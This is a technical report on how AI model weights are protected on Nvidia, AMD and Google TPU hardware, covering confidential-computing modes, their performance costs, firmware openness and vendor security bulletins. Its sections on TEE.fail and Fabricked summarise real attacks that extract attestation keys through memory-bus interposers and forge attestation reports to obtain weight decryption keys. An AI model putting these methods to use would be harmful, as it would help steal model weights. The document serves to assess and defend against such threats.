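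Model weights are probably unencrypted in the B200's memory, though sources disagree about Blackwell GPUs. Gu and colleagues and Jain and colleagues both describe data in Blackwell GPU memory as plaintext. Asad and Grunseid write that weights stay encrypted there, but they state this as background and assumed that the system was secure. NVIDIA's notes mention memory encryption for only one product, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, whose memory chips are outside the GPU package.

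That difference makes sense, because an attacker with access to the circuit board can reach the wires to external memory much more easily than HBM. They would have to open the chip package to probe HBM, which Gu and colleagues expect would probably destroy it. Nvidia's threat model excludes such attacks.

| GPU | Memory in confidential mode | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper H100 and H200 | Plaintext HBM behind the firewall | Unencrypted |
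| Blackwell B200 | Probably plaintext HBM behind the firewall | Encrypted |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | Encrypted external memory | One GPU per CVM as of August 2025 |
| Rubin | Unclear | Nvidia advertises protection across the rack |

Nvidia announced Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in January 2026. It advertised confidential computing for a whole rack, including the CPUs, the GPUs and the NVLink connections between them. This doesn't establish that the HBM is encrypted, because Nvidia has also used the term "confidential computing" for GPUs that protect HBM with access controls instead of encryption.

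#### Removing the staging buffers

Intel, AMD and Nvidia are also working on a design called Trusted I/O, in which the CVM checks the GPU and then lets it read private memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link. The drivers would no longer have to decide what to encrypt, which would leave fewer places for mistakes. The first pieces entered Linux 6.19 in February 2026, but Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's version 590 driver still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell.

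Trusted I/O would also let a compromised GPU read the CVM's private memory on its own, which it can't do at present. A flaw in GPU firmware might then expose keys and other models that the owner never sent to the GPU.

### What the mode costs

Operators will leave protection off if it slows a service badly. Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown on a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. They ran each test twice on the same hardware, changing only whether confidential mode and TDX were on.

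| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| One GPU, standard serving software | 34 to 39% |
| One GPU, modified serving software | About 1% |
| Model with 229 billion weights on four GPUs, long answers | 1.5% |
| Same model on eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% |
| Same model on eight GPUs, short answers | 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |

In confidential mode, the GPU's calculations run at almost full speed, and part of the slowdown comes from launching them. Each launch took about 12 microseconds longer, and a serving program may launch well over a hundred small jobs on the GPU for each step of generating text. In one test with vLLM, a popular serving program, about 185 launches added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the whole sequence of jobs and launching it once, which cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04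 times in a synthetic test.

The worst figure in the table has a different cause. The serving program SGLang normally copies each token from the GPU while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, that copy made the GPU wait. Asad and Grunseid fixed this by moving the copy to a separate thread.

Encrypted NVLink accounts for most of the remaining slowdown. It reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by about 10 to 18 percent, which matters most when the GPUs exchange a lot of data, as they do while processing a prompt. Long answers spread that delay over more tokens. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the slowdown and kept 94 percent of the throughput, so some owners can reduce the slowdown by splitting a model across no more GPUs than necessary.

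These results suggest that operators can often avoid the 10 to 20 percent delay that Jain and colleagues cite as a reason they don't use the mode. The results come from a company working in confidential AI, but its method is careful and it published its unfavourable results too. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure start-up time or models spread over several servers. Spreading a model could be harder in confidential mode, which blocks network cards from transferring data directly to GPU memory. In one test, sending data from the CPU to the GPU was about 15 times slower, which mostly affects model loading time.

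The fast results required modified serving software, which was not yet standard in 2026. That software runs inside the CVM and handles plaintext weights, so an owner who adopts the changes should review them as carefully as the rest of the trusted base.

### Attacks on the CPU's protection

Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers since 2022 on weaknesses in AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines (CVMs). These weaknesses matter for the GPU because the CVM holds the session keys and the decrypted weights.

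#### TEE.fail and its predecessors

In 2025 several research groups attacked the encrypted memory of server CPUs by placing a small device called an interposer between the CPU and a memory module. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to DDR5, which current servers use. Its equipment, built partly from second-hand parts, cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000.

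The attack exploits the way CPUs encrypt very large memories quickly, which is to always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. Someone who watches the bus can't decrypt the memory directly but can see when a value repeats, and Chuang and colleagues used such patterns to work out secret keys. On an Intel CPU that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date, they extracted the key that certifies attestation reports, which let them sign a report for any software. On an AMD machine, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a CVM.

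This also undermined the attestation of Nvidia GPUs, although Chuang and colleagues didn't break the GPU's own key. Trust in the GPU depends on the CVM, which they called the "trust anchor" for Nvidia's confidential mode, according to SecurityWeek. They forged the CPU's report and presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. They then passed Nvidia's checks while running programs with no protection.

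A thief might be able to steal the weights without touching the server that runs the model. They could extract a key from their own machine, use it to forge a report, and send that report to the owner's key service to request the key to the weights. They would also need the encrypted weights file and a connection to the key service, which an insider at the cloud company might have. An owner can make this much harder by releasing keys only to specific CPUs that it knows are in a secure building. Chuang and colleagues mention this approach and say that some services have started verifying machines' locations.

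#### What the vendors said

In its response, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its earlier position that its protections don't cover physical attacks of this type. AMD takes the same view of SEV-SNP in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no fixes. Chuang and colleagues add that Intel told them a microcode update couldn't change how existing CPUs encrypt memory.

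That is consistent with what the vendors had promised, but it leaves a gap for owners who assumed that confidential computing made a server's location unimportant. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access and could let an attacker run their own code on the CPU's security processor. AMD also considered this attack outside the threat model, but released fixes in December 2025 as an extra precaution.

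#### An attack without physical access

Fabricked, an attack described in a USENIX Security 2026 paper, challenges the mode's purpose more directly because it needs only control of the host's software. It exploits flaws in how AMD's EPYC processors set up memory routing during start-up. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack worked every time and that a malicious cloud host could use it to read and write a CVM's memory and forge its attestation reports. An owner whose CVM ran on a vulnerable CPU would therefore still have had to trust the host.

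### Native support or a bridged enclave

Nvidia's mode depends on both the CPU and the GPU, and other arrangements change which components must be trusted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two broad designs by whether the accelerator has its own confidential computing features.

An accelerator with native support for confidential computing, such as Nvidia's H100, isolates its memory, proves its identity and decrypts the data it receives. In Nvidia's form of native support, software on the CPU handles the weights in plaintext and encrypts them again for the accelerator, so the CPU also needs a protected environment.

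In the other form, only the accelerator has the key. The host passes along a file it can't read, and the accelerator requests the key from the key service by presenting its own attestation report. This would remove the guest operating system and the CPU from the part of the trusted base that handles weights. The accelerator's firmware would have to do more, including communicating securely with the key service, so some of the complexity would move into code that is harder for outsiders to inspect.

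In the second design, the operator connects an ordinary accelerator to a protected environment on the CPU. The CPU or hypervisor allows only that environment to use the accelerator, or the operator treats the whole virtual machine as the protected environment. This works with chips that lack a confidential mode, but the weights cross the bus unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the design isn't "airtight" and may be open to side-channel attacks.

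A bridged design can still protect weights well if the owner trusts whatever enforces the exclusive access. On most clouds that is the hypervisor, which Nvidia's mode was supposed to remove from the trusted base. The owner also gets no signed report from the accelerator, so they have to rely on the CPU's side to establish which firmware the accelerator is running.

### Apple's models on Google's servers

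The largest announced use of Nvidia's mode is in Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the service that runs Apple's larger AI models for its customers' devices. The service originally used only Apple's own chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026 Apple began extending it to Google Cloud, using Blackwell GPUs, as Nvidia confirmed, together with Intel CPUs that support TDX and Google's Titan security chip.

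Apple's main concern is the privacy of users' requests, but the same machines also hold Apple's models. Apple decided not to rely on confidential computing alone. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* counts every component as part of Apple's trusted base, from the firmware through the host and guest operating systems to the application. Apple gives side-channel attacks from outside the CVM as one reason, and an attack like Fabricked would be another.

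Apple therefore tries to make the host trustworthy, even though the confidential mode is supposed to make that unnecessary. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Google and Apple built an open-source host stack for the service so that outsiders can inspect it. Cloud companies normally keep their host software closed to customers. Apple also promised to publish all the service's binaries and give researchers access to live servers.

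Two of Apple's other measures are relevant to the weaknesses that TEE.fail exposed. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, so an unlisted machine should not be able to join the service with a forged report alone. For components that could leak user data, Apple also requires evidence from at least two roots of trust made by independent vendors, so someone who had extracted an Intel key would still have to defeat the other vendor's root of trust.

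Apple also tries to contain an intruder in the serving program. A separate process does the initial parsing of network data, so a parsing bug there wouldn't immediately give an attacker access to the model. The service restarts its shared inference software frequently to limit how long an intruder can stay, and keeps its attested keys in a separate CVM that isn't exposed to outside input. Other model owners could copy these measures even without Apple's influence over its suppliers.

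The open host stack doesn't include Nvidia's GPU firmware, which remains closed source. Apple said in June it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer, so the service's first users had fewer of them.

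## AMD's open drivers and closed firmware, and what openness lets outsiders check

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in data-centre GPUs, publishes much more of its accelerator software than Nvidia does. Anyone can read the source code of AMD's kernel driver, its runtime libraries and a driver for sharing GPUs between virtual machines, but AMD's firmware is as closed as Nvidia's. AMD's recent data-centre GPUs, sold under the name Instinct, are the MI300 series, the MI350 series from 2025 and the MI400 series from 2026.

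### From a program to the GPU

AMD's counterpart to CUDA is ROCm, which includes compilers, math libraries and a runtime. A serving program usually calls HIP, a ROCm interface whose functions closely resemble CUDA's. HIP passes the work to a lower-level runtime library, which opens AMD's device files and sends requests to the kernel.

The kernel driver, amdgpu, is part of the standard Linux kernel. It starts the GPU, allocates its memory and writes its page tables. Its computing component, amdkfd, which was once a separate driver, sets up the queues through which programs send work to the GPU. As on Nvidia's GPUs, a program then writes commands to its queue and rings a doorbell, without the kernel approving each command.

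A DMA engine on the GPU, called SDMA, can copy the weights into GPU memory. According to *Core Driver Infrastructure*, a chapter of the Linux kernel's documentation, the driver also uses SDMA to update the GPU's page tables, and ordinary programs can use it too.

AMD's open-source amdgpu driver does most of the GPU's memory management, so outsiders can check how it decides which program gets which page. On recent Nvidia GPUs, closed GSP firmware does part of this work.

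### What stays closed

The driver treats the GPU as a collection of hardware blocks, and several of them contain small processors that run AMD's firmware.

| Component | Job | Can outsiders read it? | Can an owner run their own build? | What a compromise could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCm runtime | Loads data and starts work | Yes | Yes | Copy weights out of the serving program |
| amdgpu and amdkfd | Allocate memory, write page tables, create queues | Yes | Yes, if they control the operating system | Read any program's weights |
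| Security processor (PSP) | Checks and loads firmware for other blocks | No | No | Load malicious firmware into those blocks |
| Scheduler | Switches between programs' queues | No | No | Possibly run a queue with another program's memory access |
| Copy and compute engines | Move data, launch calculations | No | No | Read GPU memory |
| Power controller (SMU) | Manages clocks, power and resets | No | No | Stop the GPU, possibly leak some data |

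The PSP, which AMD's bulletins call the AMD Secure Processor, has the most power. When the driver loads a firmware image, the PSP checks the image's signature and stores it in protected memory, so the operating system can't alter it while it runs. An owner can therefore choose between versions AMD has signed but can't substitute their own.

AMD has also moved some work from the driver into firmware. The driver used to manage the GPU's queues through its own control queue. From generation 11 of AMD's graphics engine, a firmware scheduler called MES does this instead. The MI300 and MI350 series use generation 9 engines, which have an older firmware scheduler.

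### AMD's security bulletins

AMD's largest recent GPU bulletin, published on 12 May 2026, covers 21 flaws. AMD (2026) lists Instinct models from the MI200 or MI300 generations as affected by 13 of them. It lists no MI350 models, and its lists leave out products AMD believes are unaffected.

| Where the flaw was | Number | Worst effect AMD describes | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security processor | 7 | Reading or writing protected memory, possibly running code | AMD found 6, an Apple researcher 1 |
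| Open driver for sharing GPUs (GIM) | 2 | A local user gains higher privileges | One outside researcher found both |
| Separation between virtual machines | 2 | One tenant reads and alters another's data | AMD |
| Graphics interface | 1 | Some loss of integrity | AMD |
| Remote management firmware | 1 | Reading a small area of memory | AMD |

The flaw that comes closest to allowing theft of weights is CVE-2024-36323, which AMD scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity. The GPU didn't properly separate the registers of its JPEG decoders, so a malicious tenant could access decoders assigned to someone else's virtual machine and possibly read and write that tenant's data. AMD released a fix for the MI300 series in December 2024 but didn't describe the flaw until 17 months later. The delay gave operators time to update before attackers learned of the problem, but it also left model owners with no particular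 reason to insist on the fixed version.

Another flaw, CVE-2022-23817 in the security processor's operating system, took much longer to fix. The bulletin dates the fix to May 2022 for some workstation cards and to September 2025 for the MI210 and MI250 data-centre cards, more than three years later. The flaw is hard to exploit because an attacker needs a malicious application already running on the security processor.

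AMD won't fix the remote management flaw because it is in start-up code that the factory locks permanently. AMD also says this firmware holds no GPU data that could leak, and scored the flaw at only 1.8.

In an earlier bulletin, AMD (2026) disclosed that its video decoder firmware had shipped with debug code still active, which let an attacker send the firmware a malicious command. AMD (2025) also reported a minor flaw that could expose data left behind by a trusted driver on the security processor.

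AMD's bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks* covers leaks of leftover data, the kind that LeftoverLocals exploited. The optional mode that clears this data slows a GPU most when it would otherwise run several processes at once, so a node that runs a single large model should lose little speed. On a shared MI210, however, stopping leaks between virtual machines requires a new host driver and a firmware update, which only the cloud company can install.

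### The argument for openness

AMD presents its open software as a benefit to customers. In a white paper on the MI350 series, AMD argues that open source lets everyone inspect a complex set of software and adapt it, and cites the Frontier and El Capitan supercomputers as demanding users. To conclude that a model owner is safer with an open driver, one has to accept four claims:

1. People outside AMD read the code.
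2. They find flaws that could expose weights.
3. An owner can build the driver from source and run that build in place of AMD's.
4. The firmware that stays closed is too small or too weak to matter much.

#### Who reads the code

Outsiders read the code of AMD's open driver, amdgpu, at least some of the time. The change log of the Linux kernel (2026) includes a fix by Ziyi Guo, who has a Northwestern University email address, that adds a missing check on a number programs pass to the driver. In February 2025, an engineer at the cloud company Alibaba fixed a possible buffer overflow in the driver's power-management code. Cloud companies have a direct interest in this work because a flaw in the driver could let one of their customers attack another.

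Open code also helps people who aren't looking for bugs. Gu and colleagues relied on Nvidia's open kernel modules but couldn't read the CUDA library's source code. On AMD's GPUs they could have followed the weights through the runtime as well, until the GPU's firmware takes over.

Attackers can also read the code and every fix. Guo wrote the patch on 8 February 2026, and it reached the 6.18 kernel series on 9 June. Kernel developers normally post patches in public, so an attacker may have had four months to study the flaw before some servers could install the fix.

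#### What they find

SecurityWeek's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* reports that two researchers at SecMate found CVE-2026-43603 in AMD's Linux driver. A program could make the driver use an unchecked reference, which might crash the system. A crash would interrupt a service without revealing its model weights.

The two flaws in GIM are better evidence. GIM runs on the cloud company's host and divides an Instinct GPU among virtual machines through SR-IOV. AMD published the source code for GIM's Instinct version in April 2025, and fixes for both flaws followed that September. Maher Azzouzi reported the flaws through AMD's bug bounty programme. One allowed a local user to write outside a buffer and gain higher privileges, which could expose the memory of ordinary guests. Tenants don't normally have accounts on the host, so an attacker would need to break into it first.

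The May bulletin lists 17 flaws in closed firmware or hardware, including some in products other than Instinct. AMD found 16 and outsiders found one. Outsiders also found both flaws in the open GIM driver. This fits the claim that openness helps outsiders find flaws, but the numbers are small. GIM may also have been easier for researchers to test because it runs on an ordinary CPU.

AMD's driver had been public for years before Sorensen and Khlaif published the LeftoverLocals leak, which is evidence against the claim that open code leads outsiders to find flaws quickly. Outsiders can also find serious flaws without source code, as Google's researchers did with EntrySign.

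#### Whether a rebuilt driver can replace AMD's

An owner with a bare-metal server or a passthrough GPU can build amdgpu from source and leave out features that a model server doesn't need, such as support for monitors. AMD also publishes the source and build instructions for ROCm components, including AMD SMI, its tool for monitoring and managing GPUs. If the owner uses measured boot, they can calculate the expected hash of their own build and configure a key service to accept only that hash. On Nvidia's GPUs, owners can rebuild the kernel modules but not CUDA.

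Building from source protects against a tampered binary, but any mistakes in the source remain. The owner also has to rebuild and test the software for every security update, which few companies would do without a dedicated team.

A tenant can't replace the software on a shared host. If the cloud company shares GPUs through GIM, the tenant can read GIM's source but can't easily check which build the host is running. AMD's management library for such hosts can list the GPU's firmware and virtual functions, but it runs on the host, so a dishonest administrator could alter the result. Some hosts don't use GIM. A July guide from AMD (2026) describes a separate driver, DVX, for sharing MI350 GPUs on VMware's ESXi hypervisor.

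#### How much the closed firmware can do

AMD's firmware images are mostly much smaller than Nvidia's GSP-RM, partly because the amdgpu driver does work that Nvidia gives to the GSP. Smaller firmware has less room for bugs, but it can still have complete control. AMD's security processor loads the firmware for the other blocks, so anyone who took it over could probably reach the weights, even if outsiders had carefully reviewed the driver. Of the 13 flaws that affect Instinct GPUs, 11 were in closed firmware or hardware.

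A company can also keep the open part of its software small by moving work into firmware, as Nvidia did with the GSP. AMD's open driver still does more than Nvidia's, but AMD has moved some work into firmware too, with MES.

Because amdgpu and ROCm are open source, model owners are more likely to learn about mistakes in them and have more control over which version they run. They still depend on AMD for everything the security processor loads.

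### Protecting an Instinct GPU from its host

Open code does nothing to stop a dishonest cloud administrator, so protection from the host has to come from the hardware.

AMD's data sheet for the MI350 series lists secure boot, secure updates and recovery, DICE identity and attestation, SR-IOV and protection for the links between GPUs, but no confidential mode.

That omission matters even if the tenant uses a confidential virtual machine, because a GPU without a confidential mode needs the weights in plaintext in shared memory, where the host can copy them. The host may also be able to read them in GPU memory through the PCIe bus. An owner who runs a model on a rented MI350 must therefore trust the cloud company.

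It is also unclear how a tenant would check an Instinct GPU's attestation report. AMD's *SPDM Attestation* explains how a different product, the MA35D video accelerator, reports its measurements over SPDM and how to generate a signed file of reference values. A tenant would need equivalent documentation for an MI350, which the data sheet doesn't provide.

AMD's GPUs have had a partial protection called the Trusted Memory Zone since 2020. Phoronix's *AMDGPU TMZ Support Wired Up For Linux 5.8* explains that it can stop the CPU from reading marked pages of GPU memory. It was optional, and its main purpose was to protect copyrighted video. It gives a remote owner no proof that the weights are protected, and on a shared machine the host controls the driver that sets it up.

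#### SEV-TIO

On its Confidential AI page, AMD describes extending protection from the CPU to accelerators as a key challenge that requires a shared industry security protocol. That protocol is TDISP, part of the PCIe standard. AMD implements it for its server CPUs as SEV Trusted I/O (SEV-TIO), which adds devices to the protection that SEV-SNP gives virtual machines. Intel and Nvidia are also working on the Trusted I/O design.

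The CPU's own security processor manages the process:

1. It authenticates the device and sets up encryption on the PCIe link.
2. The guest has the device's configuration locked, so that the host can't change it unnoticed.
3. The guest obtains the device's identity and configuration and checks them.
4. If the guest accepts the device, the device can read and write the guest's encrypted memory directly.

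AMD notes in its SEV-TIO white paper that the device must also isolate the guest's data from controls that host software can use. A GPU would need something like the firewall in Nvidia's H100 to do this, and SEV-TIO can't add one to a GPU that lacks it.

Linux support for SEV-TIO is incomplete. Version 6.19 of the kernel added device authentication and link encryption, but only a skeleton of the code that assigns a device to a guest. In February 2026 AMD's Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM* proposed the next stage, which lets a guest lock and accept a device. The plan then adds secure access to registers and memory, and finally device attestation.

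In the proposed version, an administrator accepts a device by writing "1" to a file, and the kernel's support for checking certificates and firmware measurements comes two stages later. This order matters for weights because, until that support arrives, a guest could set up an encrypted connection to a GPU with the wrong firmware.

SEV-TIO also depends on SEV-SNP, which researchers have broken repeatedly. In *Mior* (2026), a malicious hypervisor uses software alone to redirect the security processor's memory traffic and can then read a protected guest's memory or forge its attestation report.

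#### The MI400 series

AMD launched the MI400 series in July 2026. AMD's white paper on the MI455X, the GPU in that series for large AI services, describes a root of trust in the silicon, support for SPDM and a trusted execution environment with Trusted I/O. AMD says a guest virtual machine doesn't need to trust the host operating system, even when the guest uses several GPUs.

This would be the first equivalent of Nvidia's confidential mode on AMD's Instinct GPUs, but the white paper gives neither a date for the mode nor instructions for turning it on. In its launch announcement, AMD (2026) mentions secure boot, encrypted links between GPUs and "hardware-based protections" without naming confidential computing. In August, XPU.pub (2026) expected the MI455X to reach customers by the end of September, but having the chip doesn't guarantee that a tenant can use the confidential mode.

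| | MI350 series (2025) | MI455X (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Yes | Yes |
| Device identity | DICE | Silicon root of trust with SPDM |
| Links between GPUs | "Link security", without details | Optional AES-256 encryption |
| Sharing through SR-IOV | Up to eight partitions | Up to eight partitions |
| Confidential mode | None listed | Announced, with no date or setup guide |

The MI455X can connect to the CPU through Infinity Fabric, AMD's own link, which gives the CPU direct, cached access to GPU memory. AMD doesn't explain how TDISP, a PCIe standard, protects data on this link or how the GPU distinguishes a guest's accesses from the host's. AMD also doesn't mention encrypting the GPU's HBM, so the weights there may be in plaintext, protected by access controls, as they are on the H100.

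Up to 72 GPUs share one rack, which the operator can divide among tenants. Traffic between the GPUs passes through 12 switches in six trays, and each tray has its own CPU and start-up disk. If the optional encryption is off, the switches carry plaintext, so their software and its administrators belong in the trusted base. A tenant would need an attestation report that shows whether encryption is on.

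## Google's TPU servers and the Titan chip

Google normally both designs its TPUs and runs the servers that contain them, whereas rented AMD and Nvidia GPUs are usually in servers run by another company. Google writes the TPU firmware and runtime library, and it runs the host operating system, the hypervisor and Borg, the cluster manager that assigns programs to servers. It also makes Titan, the chip that checks how each server starts.

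Google uses TPUs for its own Gemini models, and other companies also keep valuable weights on them. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) puts the number of TPU customers at nearly 100. The newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic has committed to more than a million TPUs, buying about 400,000 and renting about 600,000.

Google still depends on some outside suppliers. Broadcom and MediaTek help design the eighth-generation TPUs and TSMC manufactures them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*. Earlier TPU servers had AMD or Intel CPUs. The TPU 8t and 8i, announced in April 2026, are the first to use Google's own Arm CPU, Axion, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*.

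| Layer | Who supplies it | What a customer renting a TPU can check |
|---|---|---|
| TPU and its firmware | Google, with design and manufacturing partners | Nothing directly |
| Host CPU | Google, AMD or Intel | Nothing directly, unless the CPU runs a confidential virtual machine |
| Host operating system, hypervisor and Borg | Google | Nothing directly |
| Titan and its firmware | Google | Published descriptions, but Titan's reports go to Google |
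| TPU runtime library | Google | The binary, but not its source code |
| Guest operating system, AI framework and serving program | Customer's choice | Everything, where the source is open |

### How Titan starts a server

A server keeps its start-up firmware in flash memory on the motherboard. Titan is a small, low-power processor that sits between that flash and the chips that read it, so it can check every byte first. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) gives this sequence:

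1. Titan holds the CPU in reset while Titan runs its own boot ROM.
2. Titan tests its memory, including the ROM, for tampering.
3. The boot ROM checks the signature on Titan's firmware, mixes the firmware's identity into Titan's keys and loads the firmware.
4. Titan's firmware checks the signature on the server's boot firmware and blocks access to the flash until the check succeeds.
5. Titan releases the CPU, which starts the boot firmware.
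6. The boot firmware loads the later stages, and can measure them and send the results to Titan.

Google can therefore identify the code a server runs from the CPU's first instruction onward, as well as any microcode update the CPU loaded before that instruction. For later boot stages, Titan relies on the boot firmware to send correct measurements, much as Caliptra does in passive mode. Titan can also guard a management controller or an AI accelerator in the same way.

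Titan checks signatures again whenever someone updates the server's firmware, and allows only authentic images into the flash. An intruder who controlled the host operating system therefore couldn't use an update to install altered boot firmware.

### The identity that the network demands

Google also has to verify that a server has a genuine Titan chip. During manufacture, each chip generates its own secret and burns it into its fuses. Another Titan chip, called a Scribe, runs this process but never receives the secret, which makes it harder for someone in the factory to copy it. The process takes place in a locked room with cameras and no people, and the Scribe loses its signing key if anyone cuts its power.

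The new chip derives a public key from its secret. The Scribe signs a record containing that key, and the record goes into a Google database. When a server joins the network, Google compares its Titan's key with the database. *Titan in depth* (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017) explains that a server's access to network resources depends on whether its start-up software passed the checks. Google can also give each machine credentials that only its own Titan can unlock.

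The credentials probably matter more than the boot check for protecting model weights. If Google's storage and key services require those credentials, a server that can't prove its identity can't fetch the weights or their decryption key.

Titan's keys depend on its firmware, as in DICE. After fixing a flaw in that firmware, Google can therefore issue certificates that only patched chips can use. The key that signs Titan's firmware stays offline, and several employees have to cooperate to use it. Titan can also sign audit logs together with a counter that only goes up, so even the machine's administrator can't delete an entry unnoticed.

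### Titan, Caliptra and the rest of Titanium

Titan is part of Titanium, Google's hardware security architecture. Titan and the flash memory are separate chips, so an attacker with physical access could tamper with the slow connection between them. According to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024), Google addresses this problem with Caliptra. Caliptra is built into the processor's silicon, whereas Titan protects the whole motherboard.

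The 2024 document places Caliptra in "CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs" but doesn't name a TPU generation that contains it.

Other parts of Titanium limit what an insider could do. Custom motherboards leave out debug ports and spare connectors. Separate offload processors encrypt storage and network traffic, so the host's main software doesn't need to. Google's control systems compare each server's report with the hardware and software it should have, and keep mismatched servers out of production. They also check each bare-metal server through a full power cycle between customers, which should catch the kind of leftover firmware change that Eclypsium made on IBM's cloud.

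All of these reports go to Google. Titanium helps Google detect a bad server or a dishonest employee, but it doesn't by itself give a customer evidence about the server that holds their weights.

### The software in a TPU virtual machine

Until 2021, Google's cloud customers sent work over the network to a TPU host they couldn't log in to. Google then began renting out virtual machines on the TPU hosts. The customer controls the guest operating system and can install any serving program, usually one built with PyTorch or Google's AI framework, JAX.

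The framework passes the model's calculations to XLA, a compiler that turns them into a program for the chip. XLA's general code is open source, but the code that targets TPUs is in libtpu, a closed-source library that Google distributes as a binary. Libtpu also allocates the TPU's memory and starts the DMA transfers that carry weights into it. On recent machines, the guest's kernel exposes the TPU through the generic VFIO driver, so libtpu does much of the work that Nvidia's kernel driver does for its GPUs.

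This arrangement keeps the kernel code small, but the weights pass through a closed library. An owner can record libtpu's hash and refuse unexpected versions, but has to trust Google about what the code does. Less is public about the TPU's firmware, and nobody seems to have published an outside study of it like Gu and colleagues' study of the H100.

The customer can turn on secure boot for the guest operating system. A virtual security chip records the guest's start-up, but the hypervisor supplies that chip, so the record doesn't protect against a malicious host. The host can also read the decrypted weights in the guest's memory, as with any ordinary virtual machine.

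### Google's first confidential TPU

For most of 2026, customers couldn't close this gap on a TPU. Google Cloud's release notes for confidential virtual machines through 2 September list machines with one Nvidia H100 or one RTX PRO 6000, but none with a TPU.

On 9 November 2026 Google announced the TPU 8tx, which uses the same silicon as the TPU 8t but has AMD EPYC host CPUs instead of Axion. In *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026), Google's Mark Lohmeyer says the TPU 8tx brings hardware-enforced confidential computing to cloud TPUs for the first time.

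AMD's security technology checks each TPU's identity and configuration before giving it direct access to the virtual machine's protected memory, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. This process closely resembles SEV-TIO, although the announcements use only the broader name SEV. AMD says that the weights stay encrypted in the host's memory and in transit, and that hardware isolates them while the TPU runs. That wording suggests that the weights are unencrypted in the TPU's HBM and protected by access controls, as on an H100. Google Cloud states as a general principle that data inside a chip package is encrypted, but doesn't apply it to any particular TPU.

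The companies haven't said who signs the TPU's part of the attestation, whether a customer can check it without a Google service, or whether the links between TPUs are encrypted. An owner would need all three answers before removing Google's host from the trusted base.

It is also unclear when customers can use the system. AMD says that its CPUs are "now powering" the TPU 8tx, but Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* listed it on 12 November as coming soon, without a date. Three days later, TechRadar reported that, according to Google's documentation, customers still couldn't attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines.

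The 8tx will also inherit any weaknesses in AMD's CPUs. Between October 2025 and August 2026, Google Cloud's release notes listed four newly discovered vulnerabilities in the processors or firmware behind its confidential virtual machines. One affected the AMD processor family that hosts the 8tx. Google's security experts have reviewed the firmware of AMD's security processor, which an ordinary customer can't do.

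### Private AI Compute

Google had already built a protected TPU service, Private AI Compute, for its own use. It runs Gemini models for phone features that need more computing power than the phone has. Google's announcement, *Private AI Compute*, describes it as "one integrated Google tech stack". The service is designed to keep users' requests private, even from Google, but the servers that handle those requests also hold Google's weights.

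The CPU servers at the front run in confidential virtual machines with AMD's SEV-SNP, but the TPU servers behind them have no equivalent. Google's technical brief *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a "hardened TPU platform", available from the sixth TPU generation on, with protections comparable to those of a typical trusted execution environment. Administrators can't open a command line on these servers, even in an emergency. Google's attestation starts from the Titan chip and covers the software from the first changeable code up to the operating system.

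#### How Borg Prime passes trust along

Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, trace how a phone comes to trust a TPU that it never contacts directly:

1. The phone encrypts its request so that only the holder of a particular private key can open it. Keystore, Google's key service, holds that key.
2. The front-end server sends its attestation report to Borg Prime, the central controller for all the programs on Google's network. If the report is right, Borg Prime returns a signed token that soon expires.
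3. Keystore accepts the token and performs the decryption for the front-end server.
4. The front-end server passes the request to another protected server, which chooses a TPU server. Each server accepts the others because Borg Prime has signed a token for its key.
5. The TPU server produces the answer, and a separate server filters it before it goes back to the phone.

Keystore accepts Borg Prime's decision without verifying the signature on the front-end server's report, and the other servers also accept the decision. Anyone who controlled Borg Prime could therefore admit a server with altered software, and every other part of the system would treat it as genuine.

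#### What NCC Group reviewed

Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the design before launch. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the project, with the technical work running from April to September 2025:

| Work | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Architecture of the whole system | 21 |
| Encryption and attestation between servers | 20 |
| Front-end server, hiding of users' addresses, transparency log, crash dumps and outbound connections | 44 |
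| Public report | 15 |

Anderson and colleagues left out AMD's SEV-SNP platform, the phone apps and the code of ALTS, Google's protocol for encrypted connections between servers. The architecture review included the hardened TPU platform, but the detailed reviews covered only a few settings of the model-serving program that runs on it. The consultants therefore examined the layer that holds the weights less closely than the front-end server, whose full source code they read.

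The consultants reported 11 findings, and their table rates three as medium, four as low and four as informational. Two of the medium findings, which the summary rates lower than the table does, were flaws that could let an attacker exhaust a server's memory. The third was that someone who compared the timing of connections and requests might work out which user sent a request, though many simultaneous users would make that hard. Another finding was that the connection protocol doesn't check a complete record of its own messages, which might allow attacks that the consultants couldn't specify.

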